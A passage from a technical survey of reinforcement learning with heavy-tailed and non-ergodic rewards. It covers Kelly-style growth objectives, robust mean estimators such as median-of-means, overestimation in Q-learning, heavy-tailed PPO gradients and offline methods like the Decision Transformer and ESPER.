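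The models lost money mainly because they forecast poorly. On the bets they placed, every model's probabilities were less accurate than the market's. Stake sizes made the losses worse. Nearly every model discussed the Kelly rule, but many then bet the same amount each time or improvised. In one attempt, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct fractional Kelly function, never used it, and eventually bet 98% of its remaining money on one match by accident. The results show that an agent can know the growth rule and still go bankrupt, but they provide little evidence about growth as a training objective because Grady and colleagues did not train the models on this reward.

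Training on log wealth raises a problem of its own, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A single bankrupt rollout would then swamp all the others. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, met this problem when they trained a language model with 120 billion parameters on long trading tasks, among many others. Their training compares 16 rollouts of the same task and gives each an advantage, a number that says how strongly to encourage or discourage what the model did in it. If $X_i$ is the factor by which rollout $i$ multiplied its starting wealth, the advantage is

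$$A_i = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\frac{X_i^{\beta}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j} X_j^{\beta}} - 1\right], \qquad K = 16.$$

At $\beta = 1$, this compares each rollout's wealth with the group's average wealth. As $\beta$ approaches 0, it becomes the difference between the rollout's log wealth and the group's average log wealth, which is the Kelly objective. For $\beta$ between 0 and 1, a bankrupt rollout gets $-1/\beta$ instead of minus infinity. Zarov and colleagues chose $\beta \approx 0.26$, which gives a bankrupt rollout about −3.9 before a final rescaling. On their training rollouts, the resulting advantages had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the pure Kelly advantages, compared with 0.82 for the standard method. These correlations compare training signals and don't measure trading profits.

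The limit on the penalty changes the objective slightly. With very large groups, the policy with the highest average of $X^\beta$ scores best. In the coin toss, that policy stakes about 34% and achieves 88% of the maximum growth rate. The limit also means that a tiny chance of ruin no longer outweighs everything else. In the three-round example that Doctor and colleagues used against the growth rule, the sensible option, which almost certainly makes the person rich, would score highest under this objective.

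### Adding a geometric mean to the objective

Learning a transformation requires complete rollouts. Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, avoid this by keeping the usual objective and adding a term for growth:

$$\max_\pi\; \big\{\lambda\, g_\pi + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[G]\big\}.$$

Here $G$ is the discounted return, $g_\pi$ is the growth rate of a single endless rollout, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of growth. They prove that when returns follow a random process with proportional growth $\mu$ and volatility $\sigma$, the growth rate is $\mu - \sigma^2/2$, averaged over the states the policy visits, so volatility directly reduces growth. A geometric mean, which multiplies the growth factors and takes a root, captures this loss.

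An ordinary geometric mean fails when rewards can be negative, so the algorithm uses a substitute. It adds up the rewards in a sliding window of $N$ steps and takes the $N$-th root of the total's size, keeping its sign:

$$\hat g_t = \operatorname{sgn}(\hat R_t)\,|\hat R_t|^{1/N}, \qquad \hat R_t = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} r_{t+i}.$$

This term only loosely estimates growth, because it never compares the rewards with the return accumulated so far. It mainly compresses large totals. With $N = 2$, a gain of 100 counts as 10, which discourages gambling on rare large rewards. But a loss of 100 counts as −10, so the term also understates large losses.

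In their 2026 tutorial, Baumann and colleagues report that the method learns a winning strategy in the coin toss with $\lambda = 1$. A winning strategy does not necessarily make wealth grow fastest, however. With a two-round window, the constant stake that maximizes this term is between about a third and a half of the agent's wealth, depending on how far ahead the agent looks. At a stake of one half, median wealth stops growing. Wider windows bring the maximizing stake closer to 25%.

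Sheng and Baumann tested the method on two benchmarks, with ordinary multi-step Q-learning as the baseline. Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state, and the multi-step version uses several rewards for each update. In Lunar Lander, where an agent lands a spacecraft, they used $N = 2$, and every non-zero $\lambda$ they tried beat the baseline. In cart-pole, they used $N = 5$, and most non-zero values of $\lambda$ beat the baseline. The mean return rose along with the median. They plot returns over 100 episodes but give no table of scores, so the size of the gains is hard to judge.

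In Lunar Lander, the new method used separate windows, while the paper describes the baseline as using overlapping ones, and this difference could explain part of the gain. The experiments used the same conditions for training and testing, and the method works only when the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions. Users also have to tune $\lambda$ and $N$.

### Repeating the decision during training

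In *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026) train an agent on episodes in which it faces the same choice for several rounds and carries its wealth over between rounds. Their method leaves the reward and the objective unchanged.

In their first experiment, a safe action multiplies wealth by 1.2. A risky action halves it with probability $p$ and otherwise doubles it. The risky action has the higher expected wealth as long as $p$ is below $p_E$, and the higher growth rate as long as $p$ is below $p_T$:

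$$0.5\,p_E + 2(1-p_E) = 1.2 \;\Rightarrow\; p_E = \frac{0.8}{1.5} \approx 0.53,$$

$$0.5^{\,p_T}\cdot 2^{\,1-p_T} = 1.2 \;\Rightarrow\; p_T = \frac{\ln(2/1.2)}{\ln 4} \approx 0.37.$$

Between these two points, the objectives lead to different actions. At $p = 0.45$, the risky action multiplies expected wealth by 1.325 per round but typical wealth by only 1.07.

In each setting, 40 agents trained for 10,000 episodes with a deep Q-network, a neural-network version of Q-learning. Agents that made one decision per episode switched to the safe action near 0.53. With repeated decisions, the switching point moved quickly towards 0.37.

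A second experiment let agents choose what fraction of their wealth to invest in an asset that either triples or falls to a fifth of its value. Someone who maximizes expected wealth should invest everything once the chance of a gain exceeds 29%. At a 50% chance, the Kelly stake is only 37.5% of wealth. Agents trained on single rounds invested nearly all or nothing, while those trained on up to 20 rounds came close to the Kelly stakes. A single agent could also learn the stakes for all probabilities, but this took more episodes and longer games and was harder to stabilize.

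It is surprising that this works, because the reward in the second experiment was just the final wealth minus the initial wealth. As in the coin toss, the constant stake that maximizes expected wealth is the same for one round as for twenty, so an agent that had learned this objective perfectly would still invest everything. The growth-optimal behaviour must therefore come from some imperfection in the learning.

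Verbruggen and colleagues attribute the effect to the agents' experience, in which typical outcomes dominate. In their 2026 tutorial, Baumann and colleagues similarly note that extremely lucky rollouts become exceptionally rare as the number of rounds grows. If that is the whole explanation, the effect depends on a shortage of data, and more episodes would bring back the all-or-nothing policy.

The rarity of lucky games seems to explain only part of it. Suppose an agent always invests everything at a 50% chance of a gain. In a 20-round game, 87% of the expected wealth comes from games with at least 18 gains. The 100,000 training episodes would include only about 20 such games, so a lack of them could well mislead the agent. But in a five-round game, 72% of the expected wealth comes from games with five gains, and about 3,100 of the episodes would be such games. Yet the agents came close to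 the Kelly stakes even when the bet was repeated fairly few times.

Details of the training may also have contributed. The Q-network's loss was quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, which pulls its estimates from the mean towards the median. Both types of agent used the Adam optimizer, which limits how far one extreme episode can move a network. The experiments do not separate these effects from a shortage of lucky games. Training with a squared loss and many more episodes would help separate them.

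PPO's failure in the coin toss is a reason not to rely on repetition alone. That agent also bet repeatedly and carried its wealth from one bet to the next, but a few very lucky episodes made large stakes look attractive, even though they were far too few to estimate the expected return. More data may therefore undo the benefit of repetition long before there is enough to estimate the mean. When the reward is the change in log wealth, more data should instead bring the agent closer to the growth-optimal stake.

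### How non-ergodic is a task?

None of these methods includes a reliable test for whether a task needs it. Physicists have several measures of how far a process departs from ergodicity, but the 2026 tutorial by Baumann and colleagues lists a principled measure for reinforcement learning as an open problem. The coin toss is extremely non-ergodic, and the right correction for it is known. Nobody has established how non-ergodic Lunar Lander or reacher is, so a better score on either could come from correcting for non-ergodic rewards or from rescaling the rewards in a way that makes learning easier.

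## Lucky samples and robust estimation

An agent has to estimate its expected return from a limited number of rollouts. When rare events account for most of the average, the estimate depends mainly on how many of them the agent happened to see. This creates a preference for luck separate from the one built into the objective, and it affects even users who want the highest average.

### A rare prize

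Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky action gives 1,500 with probability 0.0005 and otherwise nothing. The risky action's mean reward is 0.75, so the safe action has both the higher mean and the higher median. A learner tries the risky action 1,000 times and then chooses whichever action has the higher average reward. With probability 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%, it never receives the large reward and correctly chooses the safe action. In the other 39% of cases, it receives the large reward at least once, so its average for the risky action is at least 1.5 and it chooses that action.

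At first, more trials make a wrong choice more likely. One win keeps the average above 1 until the 1,500th trial, so the share of learners who choose wrongly rises from 5% after 100 trials to 53% just before the 1,500th. It is still 24% after 10,000 trials and about 1% after 100,000. A single payoff has a standard deviation of about 34, so an average over 1,000 trials has a standard error of about 1.06, more than four times the 0.25 difference between the two actions' expected payoffs.

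With several risky actions, almost every learner sees a win from at least one of them. If there are 20 such actions and the learner tries each 1,000 times, the chance that none produces a win is about 1 in 22,000. The highest of the 20 averages is typically about 3.2, although each action is worth 0.75.

Learners can just as easily make the opposite mistake. If the prize is 3,000, the risky action is worth 1.5 and is the better choice on average, but 61% of learners never see a win and reject it. Learners can also miss rare disasters. An action that gives a reward of 2 each time but also loses 3,000 with probability 0.0005 is worth only 0.5, yet 61% of learners see no disaster and value it at 2.

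A learner who keeps acting can correct an overestimate more easily than an underestimate. If a learner has seen one win in 1,000 trials and keeps choosing the risky action, the action's average return will fall to 1 after 500 more losses. But a learner who has seen no wins and switches to the safe action collects no further evidence about the risky one. A learner restricted to recorded data can't correct either mistake.

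### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the highest of several uncertain estimates selects partly for luck, even when each estimate is unbiased. In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that people who choose this way should expect the chosen option to be worth less than its estimate. If three options are all worth 0 and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, and with 20 options it averages 1.87. In a 2007 correction to some of their figures, Smith and Winkler confirmed that the expected gap between the chosen option's estimate and its true value shrinks as the options' true values differ more.

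One remedy is to pull each option's estimate towards the average of its group. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler did this with a hierarchical Bayesian analysis. A learner who knows that the 20 risky actions are all alike can pool their 20,000 trials, and the pooled average exceeds 1 only 14% of the time. But if one action were better than the other 19, complete pooling would hide the difference, so the right amount of pooling depends on how much the options differ.

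### Overestimation in Q-learning

Q-learning picks the highest of several estimates at every update. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, the agent changes its estimate to

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The maximum tends to fall on an action that the agent overrates, and the update passes the inflated value back to the previous state. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), estimation errors from any source can cause this bias, including noise in the environment and the limits of a neural network. In its example with normal errors, the bias grows with the number of actions. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) adds that overestimates spread more readily than underestimates, because the agent selects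 the actions it rates highest.

Double Q-learning keeps two estimates, one to select the next action and the other to evaluate it. Suppose an agent can either take a payment of 1 or move to a state that offers the 20 risky actions. With ordinary maximization, the second option looks worth about 3.2. If the agent instead uses 500 trials of each action to select one and the other 500 to evaluate it, the estimate averages 0.75, which is correct. The estimate still exceeds the payment of 1 in 22% of cases, when the evaluation half includes a win. Splitting the data corrects the average estimate, but the agent still selects whichever action was luckiest in the first half.

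*The Mean-Squared Error of Double Q-Learning* (2020) tests Q-learning and Double Q-learning in a small game where the agent can end the game at once or go left to further states with nothing to gain. With few episodes, Q-learning often went left, but Double Q-learning did not. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) explains that Double DQN, a widely used neural-network version, removes only part of the bias. Its second estimate comes from an older copy of the same network, so the two estimates share many errors.

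### Truncated mean and median-of-means

Double Q-learning still relies on ordinary averages, which a single extreme sample can distort. *Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) studies more robust estimators for rewards with a finite moment of order $1+\epsilon$, where $0 < \epsilon \le 1$.

The truncated mean replaces extreme samples with zero:

$$\hat\mu_T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} X_t\,\mathbf{1}\left\{|X_t| \le \left(\frac{u\,t}{\log(1/\delta)}\right)^{1/(1+\epsilon)}\right\}.$$

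The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The number $u$ is an upper bound on the average of $|X|^{1+\epsilon}$, and $\delta$ is the failure probability the user will tolerate. The threshold rises with $t$, so a payoff of any given size eventually counts toward the estimate.

Median-of-means splits the samples into blocks of equal size, averages each block, and takes the median of these averages. One enormous sample can then distort only one block's average. The required number of blocks grows with $\log(1/\delta)$.

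Let $v$ be a bound on the moment of order $1+\epsilon$, measured around the mean for median-of-means and around zero for the truncated mean. Except with probability $\delta$, both estimators exceed the true mean $\mu$ by at most

$$v^{1/(1+\epsilon)}\left(\frac{C\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)^{\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)},$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on the estimator. The same bound holds for underestimates. For the plain average, the corresponding bound is

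$$\left(\frac{3v}{\delta\, n^{\epsilon}}\right)^{1/(1+\epsilon)}.$$

As $n$ grows, all three error bounds shrink at the same rate. Halving the bound takes four times as much data when the variance is finite, and eight times as much when $\epsilon = 0.5$. The robust estimators are better because their bounds depend on $\log(1/\delta)$ instead of $1/\delta$. With finite variance and a tolerated failure rate of one in a million, this term multiplies the robust bound by about 3.7 and the plain one by 1,000, ignoring constants. Bubeck and colleagues show that the plain average can be this bad, using a distribution much like the example above, in which the return is zero except for a rare large value.

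Learning algorithms need a very small $\delta$ because they make many estimates, and one bad error can mislead them. Bubeck and colleagues' Robust UCB algorithm for bandits adds a margin for error to each action's estimated mean and chooses the action with the highest total. It sets $\delta$ in proportion to $1/t^2$ in round $t$. Its regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, and is of the same order as with light-tailed rewards if the variance is finite. With heavier tails, small differences between actions take more trials to detect. An action that is worse than the best one by $\Delta$ adds regret that grows as $1/\Delta^{1/\epsilon}$. For $\Delta = 0.1$, this factor is 10 when the variance is finite ($\epsilon = 1$) and 100 when $\epsilon = 0.5$. Bubeck and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence.

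The truncated mean needs little memory, but the user has to know $u$. Because the method truncates around zero, adding the same constant to every reward can change which action the agent chooses. Median-of-means avoids both problems but needs more memory.

### Median-of-means applied to the rare prize

Each learner splits its 1,000 trials of the risky action into 20 blocks of 50 and takes the median of the block averages. A block without a win averages 0, and a block with one win averages 30. The median is above 0 only if at least ten blocks contain a win, which happens about once in 80 billion attempts. Almost every learner therefore values the action at 0 and correctly chooses the safe one. But learners also value the other two risky actions as if their rare events did not exist.

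| Risky action | True mean | Wrong choices, plain average | Wrong choices, median-of-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 1,500 with probability 0.0005 | 0.75 | 39% | almost none |
| Pays 3,000 with probability 0.0005 | 1.5 | 61% | almost all |
| Pays 2, costs 3,000 with probability 0.0005 | 0.5 | 61% | almost all |

Median-of-means would reject the second action even if its prize were a million. The learner would need about 28,000 trials before a typical block had an even chance of containing a win. Similarly, with finite variance and $\delta = 5\%$, the truncated mean discards any win of 1,500 that occurs before about the 6,000th trial.

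Keeping 20 blocks as the data grow can also bring the first mistake back. After 29,000 trials, each block has 1,450 trials, and a single win lifts its average just above 1. Median-of-means then wrongly ranks the original risky action higher 47% of the time, compared with 10% for the plain average. The guarantees still hold, because they allow errors much larger than the 0.25 difference between the actions. With 1,000 trials, no estimator can reliably distinguish a mean of 0.75 from one of 1.5 when both depend on an event that the learner has probably not seen.

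These estimators still estimate the expected return, so with enough data they lead the agent to the policy that maximizes it. Policy A from the beginning always returns about 10, while policy B usually returns 1 and occasionally 911. With 100 rollouts of each and 20 blocks, median-of-means almost always estimates B's expected return as 1 and ranks A higher. With 20 million rollouts, it almost always ranks B higher, because B's expected return is greater by 0.1. Someone who prefers A for its typical return would get A from the small sample only because the estimate of B's expected return was poor.

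### Heavy-tailed rewards in reinforcement learning

Zhuang and Sui brought these estimators from bandits into full reinforcement learning. They modified UCRL2, an algorithm that keeps a set of environments consistent with its data and plans for the most favourable one. When rewards are heavy-tailed, ordinary averages need margins so wide that the agent explores at random. Heavy-UCRL2 uses a robust estimate of each reward, which allows narrower margins.

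Their second algorithm, Heavy-Q-Learning, truncates rewards by setting any above a rising threshold to zero, and adds a bonus for actions with little data. It uses truncation because median-of-means would require recomputing the estimate from the whole history at every step.

Huang and colleagues extended the theory to problems with too many states to list, assuming expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features. They found truncation wasteful because it depends on the size of the rewards as well as their spread. If an action always gives a reward of 100, its rewards have no spread but a large raw moment. They instead fit the rewards with the Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large errors, so extreme rewards affect the fit less.

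| Algorithm | Regret, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| Heavy-UCRL2 | $DS\sqrt{AT} + (SAT)^{1/(1+\epsilon)}$ |
| Heavy-Q-Learning | $r_{\max}H^2\sqrt{SAT} + H^2(SA)^{\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)}T^{1/(1+\epsilon)}$ |
| Heavy-LSVI-UCB (linear features), worst case | $dHK^{1/(1+\epsilon)} + d\sqrt{H^3K}$ |

Here $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $T$ is the number of steps, $H$ is the length of an episode, $K$ is the number of episodes, and $r_{\max}$ is the largest mean reward. The diameter $D$ is the expected number of steps the agent needs to get between the two states furthest apart. Zhuang and Sui also prove that every algorithm has some environment in which its regret grows at least as fast as $(SA)^{\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)}T^{1/(1+\epsilon)}$. Huang and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches their worst case.

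Zhuang and Sui tested the first two algorithms on SixArms and DoubleChain, two small artificial environments, with infinite-variance rewards. Over 30 random seeds, both algorithms collected more reward than ordinary Q-learning and a Bayesian method called posterior sampling. The two standard methods did better at first but, like the learner who rejects the prize of 3,000, settled too early and never found the best transition. The robust algorithms succeeded partly because they kept exploring, so the results do not isolate the effect of the estimator.

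Zhuang and Sui built Heavy-DQN, a method for neural networks that truncates rewards at a threshold. The threshold rises with an approximate count of how often the agent has tried an action in similar states. They added heavy-tailed noise to the rewards in MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must build momentum to climb a hill, and tested the method there. Over 24 seeds, Heavy-DQN quickly came close to the best policy, while agents with unclipped rewards or rewards clipped to between −5 and 5 got stuck on worse ones.

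The added noise was symmetric, so the extreme rewards carried no information about which action was better, and discarding them did little harm. The experiment does not show how Heavy-DQN would handle a rare prize that makes an action worthwhile. Clipping rewards at a fixed limit, which is common in deep reinforcement learning, would permanently change the objective in that case. With a limit of 5, a prize of 1,500 at probability 0.0005 adds only 0.0025 to the average reward instead of 0.75. A rising threshold eventually exceeds the prize, so the whole prize counts.

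For linear bandits whose noise has a fixed moment bound, *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* lowers the feature-dependent factor in the upper bound on regret from $d$ to $d^{(1+3\epsilon)/(2(1+\epsilon))}$, where $d$ is the number of features, and raises the factor in the lower bound to $d^{2\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)}$. With 100 features and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the upper bound's factor falls from 100 to about 46, and the lower bound's factor is about 22. The dependence on time remains $T^{1/(1+\epsilon)}$.

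Chen and colleagues allow an adversary to choose the distribution of losses in every episode. Their algorithms skip losses above a threshold and correct for the resulting bias. $T$ now counts episodes, and regret grows as $T^{1/(1+\epsilon)}$ against an adversary, but only as a power of $\log T$ when the losses come from a fixed distribution. The algorithm requires the heaviness of the tails as an input, but not which of these two cases applies.

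*Quantile of Means* replaces the median of the block averages with a much lower quantile, 1/65. Its agents minimize losses, so a low estimate is optimistic and encourages exploration without a separate bonus. The method relies on a result about non-negative losses. Dividing a block's total by one more than its number of samples gives a value below the true mean with probability at least 1/13, whatever the distribution. With enough blocks, the low quantile is therefore almost certainly optimistic. For bounded losses, the algorithm matches the best known regret. It also works unchanged for heavy-tailed losses with finite variance, but with much worse constants. However, its optimism makes an action with a rare, enormous loss appear to have a low average loss until the agent has incurred that enormous loss repeatedly.

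All these analyses measure regret against the policy with the best expected return or loss, so they require that expectation to exist. *Breaking the Moments Condition Barrier* (2021) considers rewards so heavy-tailed that they may have no mean, in which case neither the truncated mean nor median-of-means is valid. It proposes averaging the medians of many blocks instead. This is useful when noise is roughly symmetric around the value of interest, but when the reward is a rare prize, the median of a small block is nearly always 0.

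Another way to avoid missing large rewards is to change how the agent explores. In *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Continuous Control Robotics via Heavy-Tailed Policies*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2022) draw a robot's actions from a Cauchy distribution instead of a normal one. A Cauchy action lands more than five scale units from the centre about one time in eight, while a normal action lands more than five standard deviations away about one time in 1.7 million. The heavy tails are in the actions, and the rewards can be bounded. In one of their tasks, a car can stop at a small nearby reward or find a larger one on a higher hill. The Cauchy policy alone made training unstable, so they also smoothed the gradient estimates with a form of momentum. The full method outperformed the alternatives on all their tasks.

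### Heavy-tailed gradients in PPO

Policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO estimate the gradient by averaging over sampled actions. Each action contributes a direction that would make it more likely, multiplied by its advantage $A$, which measures how much better it was than expected. PPO reuses each batch of rollouts for several updates, so it also multiplies by the likelihood ratio $\rho$, the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. A few extreme products can dominate the average.

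Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021), in *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, measured the kurtosis of the gradients on eight simulated control tasks. Kurtosis rises when extreme values account for more of the spread. The gradients became more heavy-tailed as training progressed. In the first update on each new batch, where every probability ratio between the new and old policies is 1, the extreme values came from the advantages, mainly the negative ones. In later updates on the same batch, the ratios added more extreme values.

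A small widening of the policy is enough to give the ratios a heavy tail. Suppose the actions follow a normal distribution and its standard deviation rises from $\sigma_0$ to $\sigma_1$ while its mean stays the same. The ratio then has a power-law tail, like a Pareto distribution, with index

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_1^2-\sigma_0^2}.$$

An increase of 10% gives an index of 5.8, and an increase of 50% gives 1.8, at which the ratio's variance is infinite.

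PPO limits the ratio by maximizing the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\kappa,\,1+\kappa)\,A\big),$$

where $\kappa$ is often 0.2. An action with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio exceeds $1+\kappa$, and an action with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below $1-\kappa$. Garg and colleagues found that this rule and PPO's other clipping steps offset much of the heavy-tailedness that reusing data creates. They do not remove extreme advantages. The formula also leaves actions with a large ratio and a negative advantage unclipped, although negative advantages were the main source of extreme values.

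Without clipping, performance fell as the number of passes over each batch rose from 10 to 20 to 30. Limiting extreme negative advantages in standard PPO, with a threshold tuned for each task, improved results on five of the eight tasks. The researchers also replaced all the clipping steps with a version of median-of-means for gradients, which averages the gradient within each block of samples and finds the point with the smallest total distance to these averages. This did better than unclipped PPO on seven tasks and came close to standard PPO but did not beat it.

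Garg and colleagues argue that clipping helps by controlling extreme values, whereas the usual explanation is that it keeps the new policy close to the old one. In support, they report that their unclipped version also stayed close to the old policy. Their evidence comes from simulated robots, and estimates of tail heaviness from finite samples are unreliable.

Later work supports part of this explanation and adds other effects of clipping:

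- *Improved Convergence in High Probability of Clipped Gradient Methods with Heavy Tails* (2023) explains that ordinary stochastic gradient descent may fail to converge when gradient noise has infinite variance, while a suitably clipped version converges.
- *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) agrees that large ratios destabilize PPO's gradient estimates, but finds that clipping can also bias them systematically.
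- *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) finds that extra biased updates can still improve learning, because they make further use of data the agent already has.
- For language models, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) reports that different clipping values had little effect on the results.
- *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that the lower limit makes a language model's policy more random and the upper limit makes it less random. Its analysis assumes bounded advantages, so this effect does not depend on heavy-tailed advantages.

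Clipping does not protect an agent from a bad objective either. The PPO agent that lost nearly all its wealth in the coin-toss game used default settings, which include clipping, and still learned to bet far too much.

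## Learning from recorded data

A hospital or a delivery company may have years of records of past decisions but be unable to let an untrained agent experiment. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy using only these records. Each record holds a state, the action someone took, the reward and the next state. The learner cannot try an action to check its estimate of the action's value, so errors go uncorrected until the policy is in use. It may prefer an action because the recorded results were lucky or because there are hardly any.

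### Copying lucky gambles

One popular approach trains a network to predict each recorded action from the state and the return that followed. The operator then enters a high target return, and the network chooses the actions that usually preceded such returns in the recorded data. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer (2021), which uses the same kind of network as a language model.

In the rare-prize example, the safe action returns 1, and the gamble returns 1,500 with probability 0.0005 and 0 otherwise. If the log contains both actions equally often, its average return is 0.875. With a target of 1, the network always chooses the safe action, because the gamble never returns exactly 1. With a target of 1,500, it always gambles, because every return of 1,500 in the log came from a gamble. Its average return is then 0.75, which is worse than the log's. With enough data, a learner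 that averages the gamble's rewards would estimate this 0.75 accurately, but the policy conditioned on a return of 1,500 would still gamble even if the log were infinite.

According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), operators usually start a Decision Transformer with a target return above the theoretical maximum, although targets that are much too high or too low make it perform worse.

A policy given even a modest target return can fall short of it on average. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example in which the log contains three actions equally often. One always pays 1, another pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5, and the third never pays exactly 1. The safe action accounts for two thirds of the rollouts that returned 1, and the gamble accounts for the other third. A policy with a target of 1 copies these proportions and averages 1 × 2/3 − 2.5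 × 1/3 ≈ −0.17.

Paster and colleagues prove when a target $z$ is reliably achievable, assuming unlimited data and a perfect network. The condition is that

$$p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}) = p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, z).$$

Knowing that a rollout reached the target must reveal nothing more about how the environment responded to the agent's actions. The gamble violates this condition because it wins once in 2,000 attempts overall, but every time in the rollouts that returned 1,500. Deterministic environments always satisfy the condition, but finding the best policy requires more. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that assumes nearly deterministic dynamics, a log that covers expert behaviour, and a unique match between returns and optimal actions.

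The repair that Paster and colleagues propose, ESPER, replaces each rollout's return with the average return of similar behaviour:

1. One network sorts the rollouts into clusters, while another tries to predict the next state with the help of the cluster labels. Training penalizes the first network whenever its labels improve these predictions, which removes information about luck. It also rewards labels that help predict the agent's actions, since otherwise all rollouts could end up in one cluster.
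2. A third network learns the average return of each cluster.
3. A return-conditioned policy trains on these averages.

In the rare-prize example, the ideal clusters would be the two actions, with average returns of 1 and 0.75. The highest target would then select the safe action.

Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on their gamble, on Connect Four and on a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048. The Connect Four opponent ignores the rightmost column 20% of the time, and part of the log comes from a policy that always plays there. The table gives each method's best average return over three seeds, out of a maximum of 1. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) is a widely used method designed to underestimate values.

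| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Decision Transformer's Connect Four score is uncertain because the paper reports it as 0.2 or less elsewhere. In the game 2048, using twenty times as much data did not improve the Decision Transformer's performance. ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its adversarial training is sensitive to settings.

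### Imitating only successes

A related method keeps the rollouts that succeeded and trains the policy to imitate them. Developers of language models often do this with correct or highly rated answers. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, shows what this optimizes. If $\pi_0$ is the policy that produced the log, the new policy is

$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)},$$

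where $Q(s,a)$ is the probability of success after action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is the overall probability of success from $s$. Exact imitation of successes never lowers the success rate. It may hardly raise it either, because the gain depends on how much the success probabilities of the actions differ.

This guarantee also holds for average returns if each return lies in a fixed range and the learner labels each rollout a success with a probability proportional to its return. In the log of the rare prize, a safe rollout would count as a success with probability 1/1,500, and a winning gamble always would. The new policy would choose the safe action 57% of the time, and its average return would rise from 0.875 to 0.893. However, the learner would need about 1,700 rollouts for each success. The method doesn't work for returns without an upper limit.

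Practitioners more often count every return above a threshold as a success. Russo gives an example with 100 options. One reliably returns close to its mean of 0.9, while the other 99 have a mean of 0.5 and mostly return something near 0 or 1. The good option exceeds a threshold of 0.8 about 92% of the time, compared with about 30% for a typical volatile option. At a threshold of 0.99, these figures are 1.5% and 6%, so imitating successes favours the volatile options. A moderate threshold can therefore speed up learning, but a very high one favours options that occasionally get lucky over one with a better average return.

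### Actions that the log hardly contains

Methods based on Q-learning average over wins and losses, so they have less trouble with lucky gambles. They can also combine good parts of different rollouts. But they compare the values of all possible actions, including those the log doesn't cover, and a neural network's estimates for unfamiliar actions can be badly wrong, a problem called extrapolation error. Taking the maximum favours overrated actions. This also happens in ordinary Q-learning, but an offline learner collects no new experience that could correct the estimates.

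The usual remedy is pessimism, which means valuing an action at the low end of the range consistent with the data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that pessimism guarantees the learner can perform nearly as well as any single policy the log covers well, whereas guarantees without it require a log that covers every policy the learner might consider.

Pessimistic bootstrapping is one such algorithm. Zhu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use a simple version as a baseline:

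1. Draw $K$ new datasets from the log by sampling its entries with replacement, so that each dataset repeats some entries and omits others.
2. For each dataset $k$, start with an estimate $Q_k = 0$. For every entry $(s,a,r,s')$, compute the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_k(s',a')$, fit $Q_k$ to these targets by regression, and repeat.
3. In each state, choose the action with the highest penalized value:

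$$\hat\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \Big[\operatorname{mean}_k Q_k(s,a) - 2\,\operatorname{std}_k Q_k(s,a)\Big].$$

Suppose individual rewards have a standard deviation of 2. The log contains 1,000 trials of one action, with an average reward of 1.0, and four trials of another, with an average of 1.6. The standard errors of these averages are about 0.06 and 1. Subtracting two standard errors from each average gives penalized values of about 0.87 and −0.4, so the learner chooses the action with more trials.

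This penalty covers only uncertainty that appears as differences between the datasets. If the delivery company's log includes five trips through the crowd, there is a 95% chance that the robot survived them all. If it did, the route looks harmless in every dataset, and the penalty is zero.

### ROAM and ROOM

Heavy-tailed rewards make this kind of pessimism unreliable, because both the mean and the standard deviation depend on a few extreme entries. Zhu and colleagues replace them with median-of-means, applied to whole value functions instead of single averages. Their method ROOM splits the log into $K$ separate parts, trains a value function on each, and chooses the action with the highest median value. A pessimistic version, P-ROOM, replaces the median with a lower quantile $\mathcal{Q}_q$:

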